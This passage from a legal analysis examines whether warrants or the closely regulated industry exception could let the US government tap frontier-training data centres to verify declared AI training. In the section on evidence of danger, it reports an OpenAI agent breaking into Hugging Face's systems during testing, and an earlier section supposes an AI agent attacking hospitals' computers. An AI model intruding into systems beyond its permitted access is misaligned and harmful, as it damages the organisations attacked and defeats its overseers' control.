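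Even then, the agency could not ask for everything. The Drug Enforcement Administration used subpoenas to collect telephone records in bulk, most of them unrelated to any of its investigations, and the Justice Department's inspector general doubted that this was legal. A standing demand for all of a data centre's traffic would raise the same objection. If the records contain users' messages, a subpoena is probably not enough after *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, in which the Court refused to let the government avoid the Fourth Amendment by ordering a company to do the search.

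The right to object may also belong only to the data centre's operator. The operator has less reason than its tenant, the AI developer, to fight a demand for the developer's files, and may not tell the developer about the demand. A law could require the agency to notify the developer and let it join the case. Notifying millions of chatbot users and hearing their objections would be impossible, so it is safer to keep their messages out of the monitoring.

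### Inspectors at private chemical and nuclear sites

Congress has already had to reconcile the Fourth Amendment with international inspections of private property, a problem that became pressing in the late 1980s. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed Soviet inspectors to permanently monitor the gates of a rocket-motor plant in Utah owned by the defence contractor Hercules. Negotiators were also working on a chemical weapons treaty that would affect many companies with no military business.

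In a 1988 law review article, *Arms Control Inspection*, David Koplow warned that the Constitution would restrict what the United States could promise about inspecting private property. Edward Tanzman took a different view that year in another article, *Constitutionality of Warrantless On-Site Arms Control Inspections in the United States*, arguing that Congress could make warrantless inspections lawful if it designed them carefully.

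Congress took the more cautious course in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code. The Act requires officials to ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials must get an administrative warrant. They have to show the judge why the international inspectorate chose the site, what they will search and when the inspection will begin and end. For some kinds of plant, the inspectorate chooses sites at random, weighted by location and by what it knows about each site. The Act generally limits routine inspections of these plants to one a year at each plant and 20 a year across the country.

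A challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Congress let a neutral plan replace suspicion only for routine inspections.

The statute that implements the Additional Protocol, an agreement giving the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access to nuclear-related sites, is similar. Under it, a judge may issue an administrative warrant either on specific evidence that a company's report is wrong or under a neutral plan. If inspectors are entitled to enter on two hours' notice or less, officials may let them in without a warrant or consent, but only as far as the Fourth Amendment permits, which leaves the constitutional question to the courts.

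Both statutes would help someone drafting a law on AI monitoring, because they show that a judge can supervise inspections whose targets an international body selects. Three current AI bills would also place a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which would already be familiar with both statutes because presidents have authorised the Secretary of Commerce to obtain warrants under them.

The comparison has limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows monitoring instruments at plants handling the most dangerous chemicals, but the American warrant procedure is designed for visits with start and end dates. Inspections under either law also generally exclude research data unless the treaty requires access to it. The chemical weapons law also lets the owner decide whether its own staff or the inspectors take samples. Training data and model weights are research data by any normal definition.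 In an AI law, Congress would therefore need to authorise access to the material it was most careful to protect in the earlier laws, and explain why a less intrusive check would not be enough.

### Why a treaty cannot remove the requirement

If the United States and China agreed to monitor each other's data centres, *Reid v. Covert* (1957) would make it hard for the American government to argue that its treaty obligations allowed it to install taps without warrants. Clarice Covert killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at a base in England. A court-martial convicted her without a jury, under an agreement with Britain that allowed American military courts to try the families of service members. The Supreme Court held that the military could not try her, despite the agreement.

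Justice Black wrote for four justices that an agreement with a foreign country cannot free Congress or the President from constitutional limits. The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but Black saw no sign that the framers meant this to let the government escape the Bill of Rights by negotiating with another country. Two other justices agreed only with the result, on narrower grounds. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), a free-speech case about protests near embassies, a majority of the Court later treated Black's principle as well established.

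A treaty can still help the government in court. It could show that monitoring serves an important purpose, and if it specified the method, it might make a neutral plan easier to defend. Negotiators can also avoid promising more than American law permits. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets a country take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it gives access for a challenge inspection. Without a similar provision, an AI treaty could leave the United States unable to comply whenever an operator insisted on a warrant and a judge refused to issue one.

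### A warrant for one training site

Suppose Congress authorises administrative warrants for AI monitoring, and the agency wants to check that a developer is training only the model it has declared. The developer owns the data centre and uses it only for training, so no public messages pass through the monitored links. The most important terms of the warrant might be these:

| Term | What the warrant would provide |
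|---|---|
| Place | The storage-network room at a named address, with no access to offices or employees' devices |
| Reason for selection | The site exceeds the legal compute threshold, and the agency drew it by lot under a published plan |
| Links | Eight fibre links, identified by number, between the storage system and the AI chips |
| Data | Hashes of the files the chips read or save, with times and sizes; no readable copy leaves the building |
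| Duration | 30 days from installation, with a new application for any extension |
| Sampling rule | 300 one-minute intervals chosen at random; the device discards everything else immediately |
| Checking | Sealed computers on site compare the hashes with the declared files and report whether they match, after a second test of any mismatch |
| Deletion | The agency deletes matching hashes within seven days and disputed ones when the dispute ends |
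| Report to the judge | Within ten days of the end date, the agency reports what it sampled and what it found, with a copy to the developer |

Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the device would sample about 0.7 per cent of them. As in the earlier sampling example, 300 checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching undeclared work that used the links during 1 per cent of those minutes, or just over seven hours. The judge should ask why the agency needs to detect work that brief. If the agency is concerned only about jobs that use the links for 10 per cent of the month, or about three days, 29 checks would give roughly the same chance. A secret training run large enough to matter would probably last far longer than seven hours, so the agency might struggle to justify all 300 checks.

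Neither side should be able to choose or predict the minutes. The agency and the developer could each load a secret number into the device, which would combine the two numbers to generate the schedule. Once the warrant expired, both would reveal their numbers so the judge could confirm that the device had followed the schedule. This would do more than an inspector's promise to choose fairly to limit the official discretion that worried the Court in *Camara* and *Barlow's*.

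The 30-day limit, the report to the judge and the new application all respond to *Berger*. But the agency would have no fresh suspicion to put in the new application. It could say only that the site still exceeded the threshold, that the plan had selected it again and that the agency had obeyed the previous warrant. Some judges would regard that as a formality. A developer could also object that the splitter diverts light all month, even when the device stores nothing. That objection would be much stronger if the device kept hashes of all the traffic and the agency examined only 300 minutes of it, as in the published hashing designs.

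### Delay, secrecy and forewarning

*Barlow's* illustrates the possible delay. The inspector first asked to enter on 11 September 1975, and OSHA did not present Barlow with a court order until 5 January 1976, 116 days later. Barlow refused again. A developer with enough chips could finish a frontier training run in 100 days. Most of the delay in *Barlow's* was avoidable, since OSHA waited about three months before going to court, but a law on AI monitoring should still set short deadlines for the agency and the judge.

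The number of warrants should be manageable if the law covers only the largest sites. Monitoring 40 of them all year under 30-day warrants would take just under 490 applications. However, *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that developers will be able to spread training across many smaller data centres with little loss of efficiency. Monitoring 1,000 sites would take about 12,000 applications a year, and judges would have little time to examine each one.

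Many businesses will consent, which makes a warrant unnecessary. According to Justice Clark's dissent in 1967, fewer than ten people a year refused San Francisco's compulsory inspections, but about one household in six turned inspectors away in Portland, Oregon, where the programme was voluntary. AI companies with trade secrets and large legal departments may refuse more often. An agency would be wise to prepare a warrant application for every site in its plan.

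OSHA worried that a forewarned employer could fix or hide some hazards while the inspector went for a warrant. The Court answered that a judge could issue the warrant *ex parte*, meaning without hearing from the business, so that the inspector could return unannounced. In *See*, it had also left open the possibility that an agency could get a warrant before being refused entry when surprise matters. An AI developer can stop a job, delete files or move the work to another site while the agency waits, even though it cannot hide tens of thousands of chips. The law could therefore require operators to preserve specified logs as soon as the agency applied for a warrant, and allow a judge to decide urgent applications without hearing from the operator.

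An *ex parte* warrant gives the developer no chance to object before the agency installs the device. The device is hard to keep secret, because the operator has to let technicians reach the cable and may need to interrupt a link. Random sampling makes secrecy less important, since a developer that knows about the tap still does not know which minutes it will record. In most cases the agency could therefore give notice, allow a few days for an objection and keep only the sampling schedule secret. Cases involving classified intelligence about a particular site may require more secrecy, and foreign-intelligence surveillance has its own rules.

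In an emergency, officials may not need a warrant or prior review before acting. The Court noted in *Camara* that the law had traditionally allowed immediate action against spoiled food, smallpox and diseased cattle. If an AI agent were breaking into hospitals' computers from a known data centre, officials could probably copy its outgoing traffic before going to a judge. The emergency would justify the tap only until they had time to apply for a warrant.

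## Whether general-purpose data centres are a closely regulated industry

An agency that wants to run a permanent tap without a warrant or a prior hearing must show that the site belongs to a closely regulated industry. The Supreme Court has recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and, most recently in 1987, automobile junkyards. Ordinary commercial data centres will very probably not become the fifth, but a small class of licensed sites that train frontier models could.

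### Liquor, firearms, mines and junkyards

The exception began with the liquor trade. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), a federal tax agent who was a guest at a party noticed a possible liquor-tax violation by the caterer. Agents came back without a warrant, and when the company's president would not open a locked storeroom, they broke the lock and took bottles. As the Tenth Circuit's *Johnson v. Smith* (2024) recounts, the Supreme Court held that Congress had broad power over liquor inspections because England and the colonies had allowed them without warrants. Congress had also allowed warrantless liquor inspections in 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment. The caterer still won, because the statute only fined people who refused entry and did not let agents break in.

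History mattered less in *United States v. Biswell* (1972). A pawnshop owner with a federal licence to deal in sporting weapons unlocked his gun storeroom after an agent told him no warrant was necessary, and the agent found two illegal sawn-off rifles. Federal gun regulation was much younger than liquor regulation, but the Court upheld the search because such regulation was important in preventing violent crime and the dealer had chosen to enter the business. Anyone who takes a federal firearms licence knows that inspectors will come, and the government sent every dealer an annual copy of the laws defining the inspectors' powers.

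In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the president of a stone quarrying company turned away an inspector checking whether the firm had corrected earlier violations. Federal law required inspections of underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice. Congress had regulated quarries only since 1966, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that the pervasiveness and regularity of regulation matter more than its age. If age were the only test, a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never face warrantless inspection, which the Court considered absurd. The Court also presumed that quarrying was dangerous because Congress had deliberately included it in a law aimed at dangerous work.

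The U.S. Supreme Court extended the category of closely regulated industries furthest in *New York v. Burger* (1987), when it held that vehicle dismantling belonged in it. In 1982, five police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn. Burger admitted that he had neither the licence nor the record of cars and parts that state law required. The officers copied down identification numbers and found that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen. Under New York law, dismantlers needed a licence, had to keep their records and stock open to inspection, had to mark their registration number on the parts they sold, and faced criminal penalties for breaking the rules. Thirty-eight other states had similar laws. New York's inspection provision was three years old, but the Court treated dismantling as a new branch of the junk trade, which the city had inspected for at least 140 years.

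In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state constitution. A New York law on data-centre monitoring would therefore need a different legal basis, even if a federal law could rely on the exception.

### Why hotels did not qualify

In *Patel*, Los Angeles argued that hotels were a closely regulated industry, and the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) disagreed. The majority found that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Justice Scalia, dissenting, pointed out that criminals had used hotels to imprison smuggled migrants and to sell children for sex. The majority answered that people can misuse practically any commercial premises, but that hotels "are not intrinsically dangerous".

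The city also relied on its rules about licences, taxes, posted room rates and clean linen. The Court thought these no more distinctive than the minimum-wage laws that cover most employers. It wrote that if such general rules were enough, it would be hard to imagine a business that did not qualify as closely regulated. One of the briefs it cited in support came from Google, which operates some of the world's largest data centres.

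The city also could not rely on old laws requiring innkeepers to take in paying guests, because those laws did not require innkeepers to admit inspectors. The majority added that the city "wisely refrains" from arguing that the inspection ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated. Little observed in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* that the Court appeared to be restricting its earlier doctrine.

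The Court did not explain how to reconcile its ruling on hotels with its ruling on junkyards. Landmark Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm that campaigns for limited government, complains that the Court has changed the deciding factor from case to case, relying on history in *Colonnade*, for example, and on the extent of regulation in *Burger*. The firm was supporting the petitioner in *Thompson v. Wilson*, the Maine lobster-boat tracking case, in which the fisherman had conceded that lobstering is closely regulated. It fears that lower courts could now treat nearly any industry as closely regulated. That is an advocate's prediction, but the Eighth Circuit has applied the exception to a rancher's dump truck, and the Tenth to underground petrol tanks.

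### How lower courts apply the factors

The Tenth Circuit drew four factors from the Supreme Court's cases: the history of warrantless inspection in the industry, how extensive and intrusive its regulation is, whether other jurisdictions regulate it similarly, and whether it would threaten public welfare if unregulated. All four relate to notice, because the exception is based on the assumption that people who enter the business cannot help knowing that inspectors will visit. A licence is good evidence of that knowledge if it is specific to the trade, but not if every business in the city needs one.

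Courts disagree about whether an industry must be dangerous to count as closely regulated. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat danger as one factor among several, while the Eighth seems to require it. The Tenth Circuit reasoned that danger can make up for a lack of a history of regulation, because people who do dangerous work should expect intrusive inspection.

The result often depends on how broadly the court defines the industry. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Co. v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2023), a lower court had upheld a rule requiring charter boats to carry equipment that reported their location to the government, because commercial fishing is closely regulated. The Fifth Circuit reversed because federal law treats charter boats separately and they account for a very small share of all fishing. But a business can belong to a closely regulated industry even if it is unusual.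 In the Eighth Circuit's *Calzone v. Olson* (2019), a rancher argued that he was not part of the trucking industry because he used his truck only for his own ranch. The court rejected this argument because an overweight truck damages the road regardless of who owns the load.

### A dog kennel in Kansas

*Johnson v. Smith* shows how the factors work in practice. Scott Johnson trains bird dogs for their owners on the Kansas homestead where he lives with his wife, Harlene Hoyt. Kansas licenses such kennels, and since 2018 it has barred inspectors from giving notice of routine visits. The kennel owes $200 if nobody makes the premises available within 30 minutes, and the state can revoke the licence if the owner refuses an inspection. The couple sued in 2022. A federal district court dismissed the case, but the Tenth Circuit revived their Fourth Amendment claims in June 2024.

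Kansas wanted the Tenth Circuit to consider all the animal businesses it licenses as a single group. The court looked only at boarding and training kennels, because Kansas licenses them separately and the dogs belong to customers, who will go elsewhere if a kennel mistreats their dogs. Kansas had inspected these kennels for 33 years, which the court thought too short to matter much. The state's detailed rules counted in its favour because they covered a small group of businesses. However, in its own survey, the court found 34 states that regulated pet businesses, of which only 20 covered boarding or training kennels and only nine allowed unannounced inspections without a warrant. No one had shown that training dogs was dangerous, either.

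Johnson also argued that an exception based on reduced privacy cannot excuse a physical intrusion, which is a search under *Jones* whatever privacy the owner expects. The court disagreed because the older cases had upheld inspections of closely regulated businesses as reasonable without denying that they were searches, and *Patel*, decided after *Jones*, did not change that approach. A data-centre operator in the Tenth Circuit would therefore probably lose the same argument about a splitter on its cable, provided the government first proved that the industry was closely regulated.

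The case went back for trial, and on 11 June 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas ruled for the couple in *Johnson v. Smith* (2025). Kansas argued that kennels were a new and emerging industry because the number of licensed kennels had grown from 189 in March 2022 to 214 in September 2024. Judge Kathryn Vratil replied that the industry had to be new when regulation began, in 1991. She also found that the state's attorney general and livestock commissioner had opposed regulating boarding kennels because they saw no demonstrated need. The state said inspections prevented disease, but its inspectors did not test animals, food or water, and private vets already visited every year.

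Judge Vratil added that surprise visits were unnecessary even if the industry was closely regulated, because serious neglect is hard to hide in half an hour and the state had never used its power to get a warrant. The state also could not rely on the clause that treated accepting a licence as consent. But her injunction is narrow. Kansas may still inspect a kennel before licensing it, after a complaint or a change of ownership, with a warrant, or with the owner's voluntary consent. It may continue surprise inspections of breeders, pet shops and other licensed businesses. According to Farm Journal's *Warrantless Searches of Private Homesteads by State Officials Ruled Unconstitutional*, the state's agriculture department said it was complying.

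### An ordinary data centre under the same factors

The government would struggle to argue from history, because officials have no tradition of inspecting data centres without warrants. It could use the reasoning in *Burger* to argue that data centres are a new branch of telecommunications. Telephone companies have been under close federal regulation since 1934, and since 1994 a federal law has required them to build networks that allow wiretaps. But investigators normally need a court order before they can listen to a call, so this history supports the data centre operator.

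Comparison with other jurisdictions does not help the government either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It regulates developers and does not provide for inspections of data centres. Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act allows the state to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Montana law cannot stop a federal tap, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. Still, a company that built a data centre in Montana under that Act could fairly say that it expected less interference than other businesses.

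General-purpose data centres closely resemble hotels in the danger they pose. They host payrolls, medical records, online shops and films, and a few customers may use them to do harm. The government could reply that junkyards are not intrinsically dangerous in the way that mines are, yet the Court included them because they were the main market for stolen cars and parts, even though the harm occurred mostly elsewhere. An industry can apparently qualify if it is central to a serious problem outside its premises. Frontier training may be central to the dangers of advanced AI, but renting out servers in general is not.

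Having many tenants in a data centre further weakens the government's case. In *Barlow's*, the Supreme Court said that owners in closely regulated industries have no reasonable expectation of privacy "over the stock of such an enterprise". The guns and bottles in the early cases were the inspected businesses' own stock, but most of what a rented data centre holds belongs to its customers. A hospital that stores its records there has not chosen to enter a closely regulated computing business, so it is hard to see why the operator's choice should reduce the hospital's privacy.

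One part of Johnson's argument would not help a data-centre operator. Kansas wanted to protect the welfare of dogs, and market pressure helps do that because owners avoid bad kennels. There is no similar pressure to prevent harm from AI models. A cloud customer protects its own data, but it has little reason to care whether its model could harm strangers, and it may prefer that the operator know nothing about the model.

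### The rules that already bind data centres

A data centre must follow building and fire codes, and it usually needs an air permit for its backup generators. Factories and office blocks face similar requirements, so after *Patel* these do little to show that data centres are closely regulated. The government would have to rely on newer national-security rules. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (June 2026) found that the United States still had no single comprehensive framework for data centres, only a growing collection of separate rules on investment, data, supply chains and exports.

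The export rules are the most demanding. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, companies have needed a licence since November 2023 to export advanced chips to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even for use in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed this in guidance on 31 May. In January, the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had relaxed the rules on direct sales to China by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips.

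The remaining gap was that Chinese companies could remotely use chips they could not import by renting them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The table shows what triggers each of the main rules.

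| Rule | What triggers it | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters rule (2023, confirmed May 2026) | Exporting advanced chips to a firm based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or with a parent there | Get a licence |
| China review policy (January 2026) | Exporting H200-class or weaker chips to China or Macau | Apply for a licence, show that the recipient will screen its customers, list certain remote users and have an independent laboratory check each shipment |
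| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Exporting or transferring chips for a data centre that provides significant compute to the same group of firms | Check who owns the customers and get a licence |
| Diversion rule (November 2026) | Sending advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Get a licence, unless the recipient is American-owned and the exporter files reports |
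| Investment review | Foreign investment in an American data-centre business | Possibly undergo a national-security review |
| Bulk-data rules | Giving countries of concern access to large amounts of sensitive personal data | Limit or avoid the transaction |

The threshold in the remote-access rule is low. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, it is 12 million units of "total processing performance" at one site or across several linked sites. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the figures it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores about 16,000, so the threshold in chips is

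$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16{,}000} = 750$$

This is under 3 per cent of the 29,000 chips in the earlier example of a 100-day frontier training run.

The rule also covers more than individual shipments. A data centre abroad that takes on a large Chinese customer after installing its chips may need a licence for the change of use. Sites that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence if they want to keep serving them. For those overseas operators, the rule is beginning to resemble regulation of the business itself.

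The export licensing rule does much less to regulate the business inside the United States. It covers data centres "wherever located", but requires a licence only for exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A company that buys chips in Texas and installs them there normally does none of these. Exporters must keep records that officials can inspect, but none of the rules in the table sets up routine, warrantless inspections of American data centres, so an American operator that complied with all of them would still have no reason to expect a tap.

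The government has also removed rules. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the export of some model weights. The Commerce Department never enforced it and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. The remaining export rules mostly regulate particular transactions, so courts would probably distinguish them from the laws in *Burger* and *Dewey*, which regulated how a business operated from day to day.

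### A licence for frontier-training sites

Congress would have a better chance with a narrower category. It could require a federal licence for any site that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and set rules for those sites alone. The rules might cover security, staff vetting, records of each large training run and reports of serious incidents. This scheme would be much closer to New York's law on dismantlers than to the general rules in *Patel*.

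*Mexican Gulf* and *Johnson* would then help the government. Both courts judged a distinct business separately from the wider industry, so the government could ask a court to judge frontier training separately from cloud computing. A licensed developer might argue that its model was harmless, but the cases of the quarry in *Dewey* and the dump truck in *Calzone* suggest that a company still belongs to a regulated industry even if it claims to be safer than the rest.

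The law would be easiest to apply to a developer that trains models in its own building with no other customers, but it would also have to deal with the many buildings that host unrelated tenants, and with chips that can train a model one week and answer the public's questions the next. A business can be closely regulated even if only part of it does the regulated work, as in Burger's case, where the U.S. Supreme Court noted that he devoted only part of his yard to dismantling. But New York let officers examine only the records, vehicles and parts covered by its record-keeping rules. An AI law should similarly confine the tap to the links that serve the licensed machines, and require the operator to keep other tenants' traffic off those links. If a developer spreads one training run over several buildings, Congress could borrow the November rule's idea of linked data centres, which share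 resources and workloads as a single whole.

The operator's position would be less certain if it only rented space to a licensed developer. The developer accepted the licence, but the operator may have signed its lease years earlier. Congress could fix this by requiring operators to hold a licence too before hosting a frontier run. Operators that did not want a tap could then decline that work and keep their other customers.

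None of the leading bills does this yet. If one passes, frontier developers will face much closer regulation, but mostly of their models. A licence to release a model gives its developer less warning of a device on the storage network than a licence for the training site would.

### Nuclear power and the problem of circular reasoning

The government's best authority for recognising a new closely regulated industry is *Dewey*'s remark about nuclear power, which the Tenth Circuit repeated in 2024. Frontier training is certainly new, since by most estimates the first models trained with more than 10^26 operations appeared only around 2025. Judge Vratil's approach would also favour regulating early, because she asked whether the industry was new when regulation began. A licensing law would probably meet that test if passed in 2027 but might not if passed in 2045.

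The comparison with power reactors is imperfect because American companies have always needed a federal licence to run one. Congress kept the technology in government hands after the Second World War and did not allow private reactors until 1954, so everyone who entered the business knew the terms. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained frontier models for years without a licence, and they could argue that the government changed the terms after they had spent billions of dollars. The quarry owners in *Dewey* lost even though they could have made a similar complaint, but they had been under federal regulation for about 15 years when the Court ruled.

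Operators will also accuse the government of circular reasoning. If a business is closely regulated because a law allows inspectors in, any legislature can avoid the warrant requirement by passing such a law. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Attorney General* (2016), a challenge to inspections of records at producers of sexually explicit material, the Third Circuit doubted that the government could reduce a business's privacy "by simply mandating those inspections", particularly if the industry was much older than the rule. For this reason, the Tenth Circuit did not count the Kansas inspection clause when it assessed how heavily the state regulated kennels.

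When deciding whether the industry is closely regulated, a court can ignore the clause that requires the tap, but it will still count the licence and the security and record-keeping rules, which Congress can write into the same Act. New York's dismantling law was less than ten years old when the Supreme Court upheld the search in *Burger*, but the courts have never said how much other regulation there must be or how long it must have been in force. A cautious Congress would therefore introduce the licence and operating rules first and start the taps a few years later. Companies that kept or renewed their licences could then hardly claim that the tap surprised them. The government would have to rely on warrants in the meantime, and the delay would be harmful if the danger is urgent.

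The rest of the law would also need a purpose other than enabling inspections. If Congress required records only so that officials could inspect them, a judge could fairly treat the requirement as part of the inspection scheme. Security standards that protect model weights from theft would be harder to dismiss, because they would be useful even without inspections.

### Evidence of danger in 2026

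The government would have more evidence of danger than Kansas had. In July, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's own testing, before any customer was involved. But a tap on a training cluster's storage links might not have recorded the incident, because it occurred during an evaluation.

An attacker would normally run a model after its release, perhaps in a different data centre, so the government would also have to explain why it needs to watch the training site. It could answer that a dangerous model can be stolen or copied as soon as training ends, and that regulators cannot evaluate a model they do not know exists.

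In its November rule, the Commerce Department formally found that large amounts of compute can train and run models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber-espionage. The Court relied on congressional findings in *Biswell* and *Dewey*, and an agency's finding would carry some weight too. But the department's finding concerns access by foreign adversaries, and the same rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social-media companies because they do not pose the same threat. An operator of general-purpose data centres would cite that exemption, in which the department accepts that the danger depends on what customers do with the chips. The operator of a frontier-training site could not make the same argument as easily.

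Congress should therefore put evidence specific to training sites on the record before it passes a law. In Kansas, an objection the attorney general made in 1991 helped defeat the state 34 years later. If federal officials testify that voluntary testing and outside auditors are already enough, operators will likewise use that testimony against the government.

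## Writing a continuous tap that meets the Burger test

Suppose that Congress has licensed frontier-training sites and that the courts accept them as a closely regulated industry. A warrantless tap must still meet the three conditions in *Burger*:

1. A substantial government interest lies behind the regulatory scheme.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to further that scheme.
3. The inspection programme is certain and regular enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant. The law must tell the business that the inspection is lawful and how far it extends, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

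New York's junkyard law met all three. Car theft was a serious problem. Stolen parts pass through a yard quickly, so officers needed to arrive often and without warning. They could come only during business hours and examine only the records, vehicles and parts that the law covered. Los Angeles would have failed the test in *Patel* even if hotels had counted as closely regulated. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the city's interest was substantial enough. But police could have protected a register from tampering while they went to a judge, and the ordinance did too little to limit which hotels they could search and when.

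The government should meet the first condition fairly easily, given the 2026 evidence of danger. The second will probably be the hardest, because the government has to explain why a judge cannot authorise the tap. The third depends mostly on careful drafting. *Burger* and *Patel* concerned officers who look around and leave, whereas a tap is permanent. The closest guides are therefore three federal appeals court rulings on compelled electronic monitoring of lobster boats, trucks and charter boats.

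### Trackers on Maine's lobster boats

Fifteen Atlantic states and the District of Columbia manage coastal fish stocks together through the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission. In March 2022 the commission told its members to require trackers on lobster boats with federal permits. It wanted better data on where the boats fish, partly to keep North Atlantic right whales from getting tangled in fishing lines. Under the rule that Maine adopted the following year, each tracker records the boat's position once a minute while it is moving and once every six hours at a mooring or dock. The tracker has to work whenever the boat is in the water, whatever it is being used for. A fisherman who breaks the rule risks a fine of at least $100 and a suspended licence.

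Frank Thompson, a fifth-generation lobsterman from the island of Vinalhaven, sued with four others in January 2024. According to Garrison, Gilliam and colleagues, in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the state also tracks his boat when he uses it for family day trips and to take islanders to the mainland for emergency treatment. They say his trap locations are in effect a trade secret, which his family has built up over decades. The district court dismissed the case, though it wrote that the intrusion would be incompatible with the Fourth Amendment "but for the Burger exception" and encouraged the lobstermen to appeal.

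Maine conceded that the tracking was a search, and the lobstermen conceded that lobster fishing was a closely regulated industry. Both sides agreed that the rule authorised an administrative search. They also agreed that Maine had a substantial interest in preserving its lobster fishery, which settled the first *Burger* condition. On appeal, Thompson tried to withdraw the concession about the industry, but the First Circuit refused to let him. The court's ruling of 18 November 2025 therefore does not decide whether lobster fishing is closely regulated. A data-centre operator would be unlikely to concede that its own industry is.

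The court in *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025) upheld the rule. The fisherman first argued that a search can be unreasonable even if it passes the *Burger* test. The court disagreed because, in a closely regulated industry, the test determines whether a search is reasonable and already accounts for the owner's reduced privacy. If other courts follow this reasoning, an operator that loses on the three conditions will not be able to argue separately that a tap is too intrusive.

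On the second condition, the fisherman argued that Maine did not need to track him constantly. He said the state could, for example, have tracked only boats fishing for lobster in federal waters, or recorded their positions less often. The court rejected this argument because the government must show that it needs to search without a warrant, but its method need only reasonably serve its purpose. The court noted that the justices in *Patel* had not asked whether Los Angeles police could have requested the registers by email. The fisherman's alternatives were all warrantless searches too, so they did not help his case.

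This part of the ruling is very useful to a government that wants a tap, because an operator could not defeat a hashing device merely by pointing out that a traffic meter would be less intrusive. But the fisherman never argued that Maine could have used warrants, so the court had little reason to examine that possibility. It cited older cases on the special position of ships at sea, and added that self-reporting, or trackers that fishermen could switch on and off, might distort the data. That risk explains why Maine wanted constant tracking, but not why a judge could not have authorised it.

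On the third condition, the fisherman accepted that the rule gave him notice and did not claim that it left officials free to search as they pleased. He objected that a search without end is nothing like a specific warrant. Judge Thompson acknowledged that constant tracking tests the limits of what earlier cases allowed, but thought that "mindless tracking devices" had an advantage over human inspectors because they make no judgement calls. The court also compared lobster boats to commercial trucks. If officials could inspect trucks only in the daytime, drivers with something to hide would travel at night. Lobstermen can likewise haul their traps at almost any hour, so a time limit would defeat the rule.

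The court accepted the scope because the trackers report only time and position, not everything that happens on board. It dismissed the comparison with *Carpenter* in a footnote because *Carpenter* concerned a criminal investigation. A later court could distinguish *Chatrie*, which the Supreme Court decided seven months after the Maine ruling, in the same way. But that court would have to address *Camara*, in which the Supreme Court rejected the idea that civil inspections involve only minor Fourth Amendment interests.

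### Trespass and the boat's private use

When Thompson asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, his lawyers, Garrison and colleagues, relied mainly on property rights. They argued that the *Burger* test rests on reduced expectations of privacy, which cannot excuse a physical trespass. In *Jones*, the Supreme Court said that the Fourth Amendment must provide at least the protection against unreasonable searches that it gave in the eighteenth century. The lawyers argued that this minimum should govern whether a search is reasonable, as well as whether one has occurred. They objected most strongly to tracking the boat when it was not being used to catch lobsters.

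They relied on two earlier appeals court decisions. In *Rush v. Obledo* (1985), the Ninth Circuit allowed warrantless inspections of day-care businesses in private homes, but only while the business was operating and only in the parts of the house that the children used. In *Taylor v. City of Saginaw* (2021), the Sixth Circuit held that parking officers conducted a search when they chalked car tyres. The city could not rely on the exception that allows warrantless inspections of junkyards, because that exception "applies to industries, not objects", so it may cover a car in a junkyard but not the same car on the street.

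Maine's lawyers thought this confused two separate steps. Their *Brief in Opposition* (Frey, Wright and Dafoe, 2026) argues that *Jones* helps a court decide whether the government has conducted a search, which Maine had conceded, and *Burger* then determines whether the search was reasonable. They read *Rush* as a case about overly broad inspections, a defect that the third *Burger* condition already covers. The Sixth Circuit never applied the *Burger* test in *Taylor*, because municipal parking is not a closely regulated industry. Maine's lawyers also pointed out that neither of Thompson's First Circuit briefs used the word "trespass".

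In *Petitioner's Reply Brief* (2026), Garrison, Gilliam and colleagues answered that courts still consider the trespass when they assess reasonableness. They also argued under the *Burger* test that a tracker cannot collect any data about lobster fishing while the owner is doing something else, so tracking at those times is unnecessary and not properly limited in time or place.

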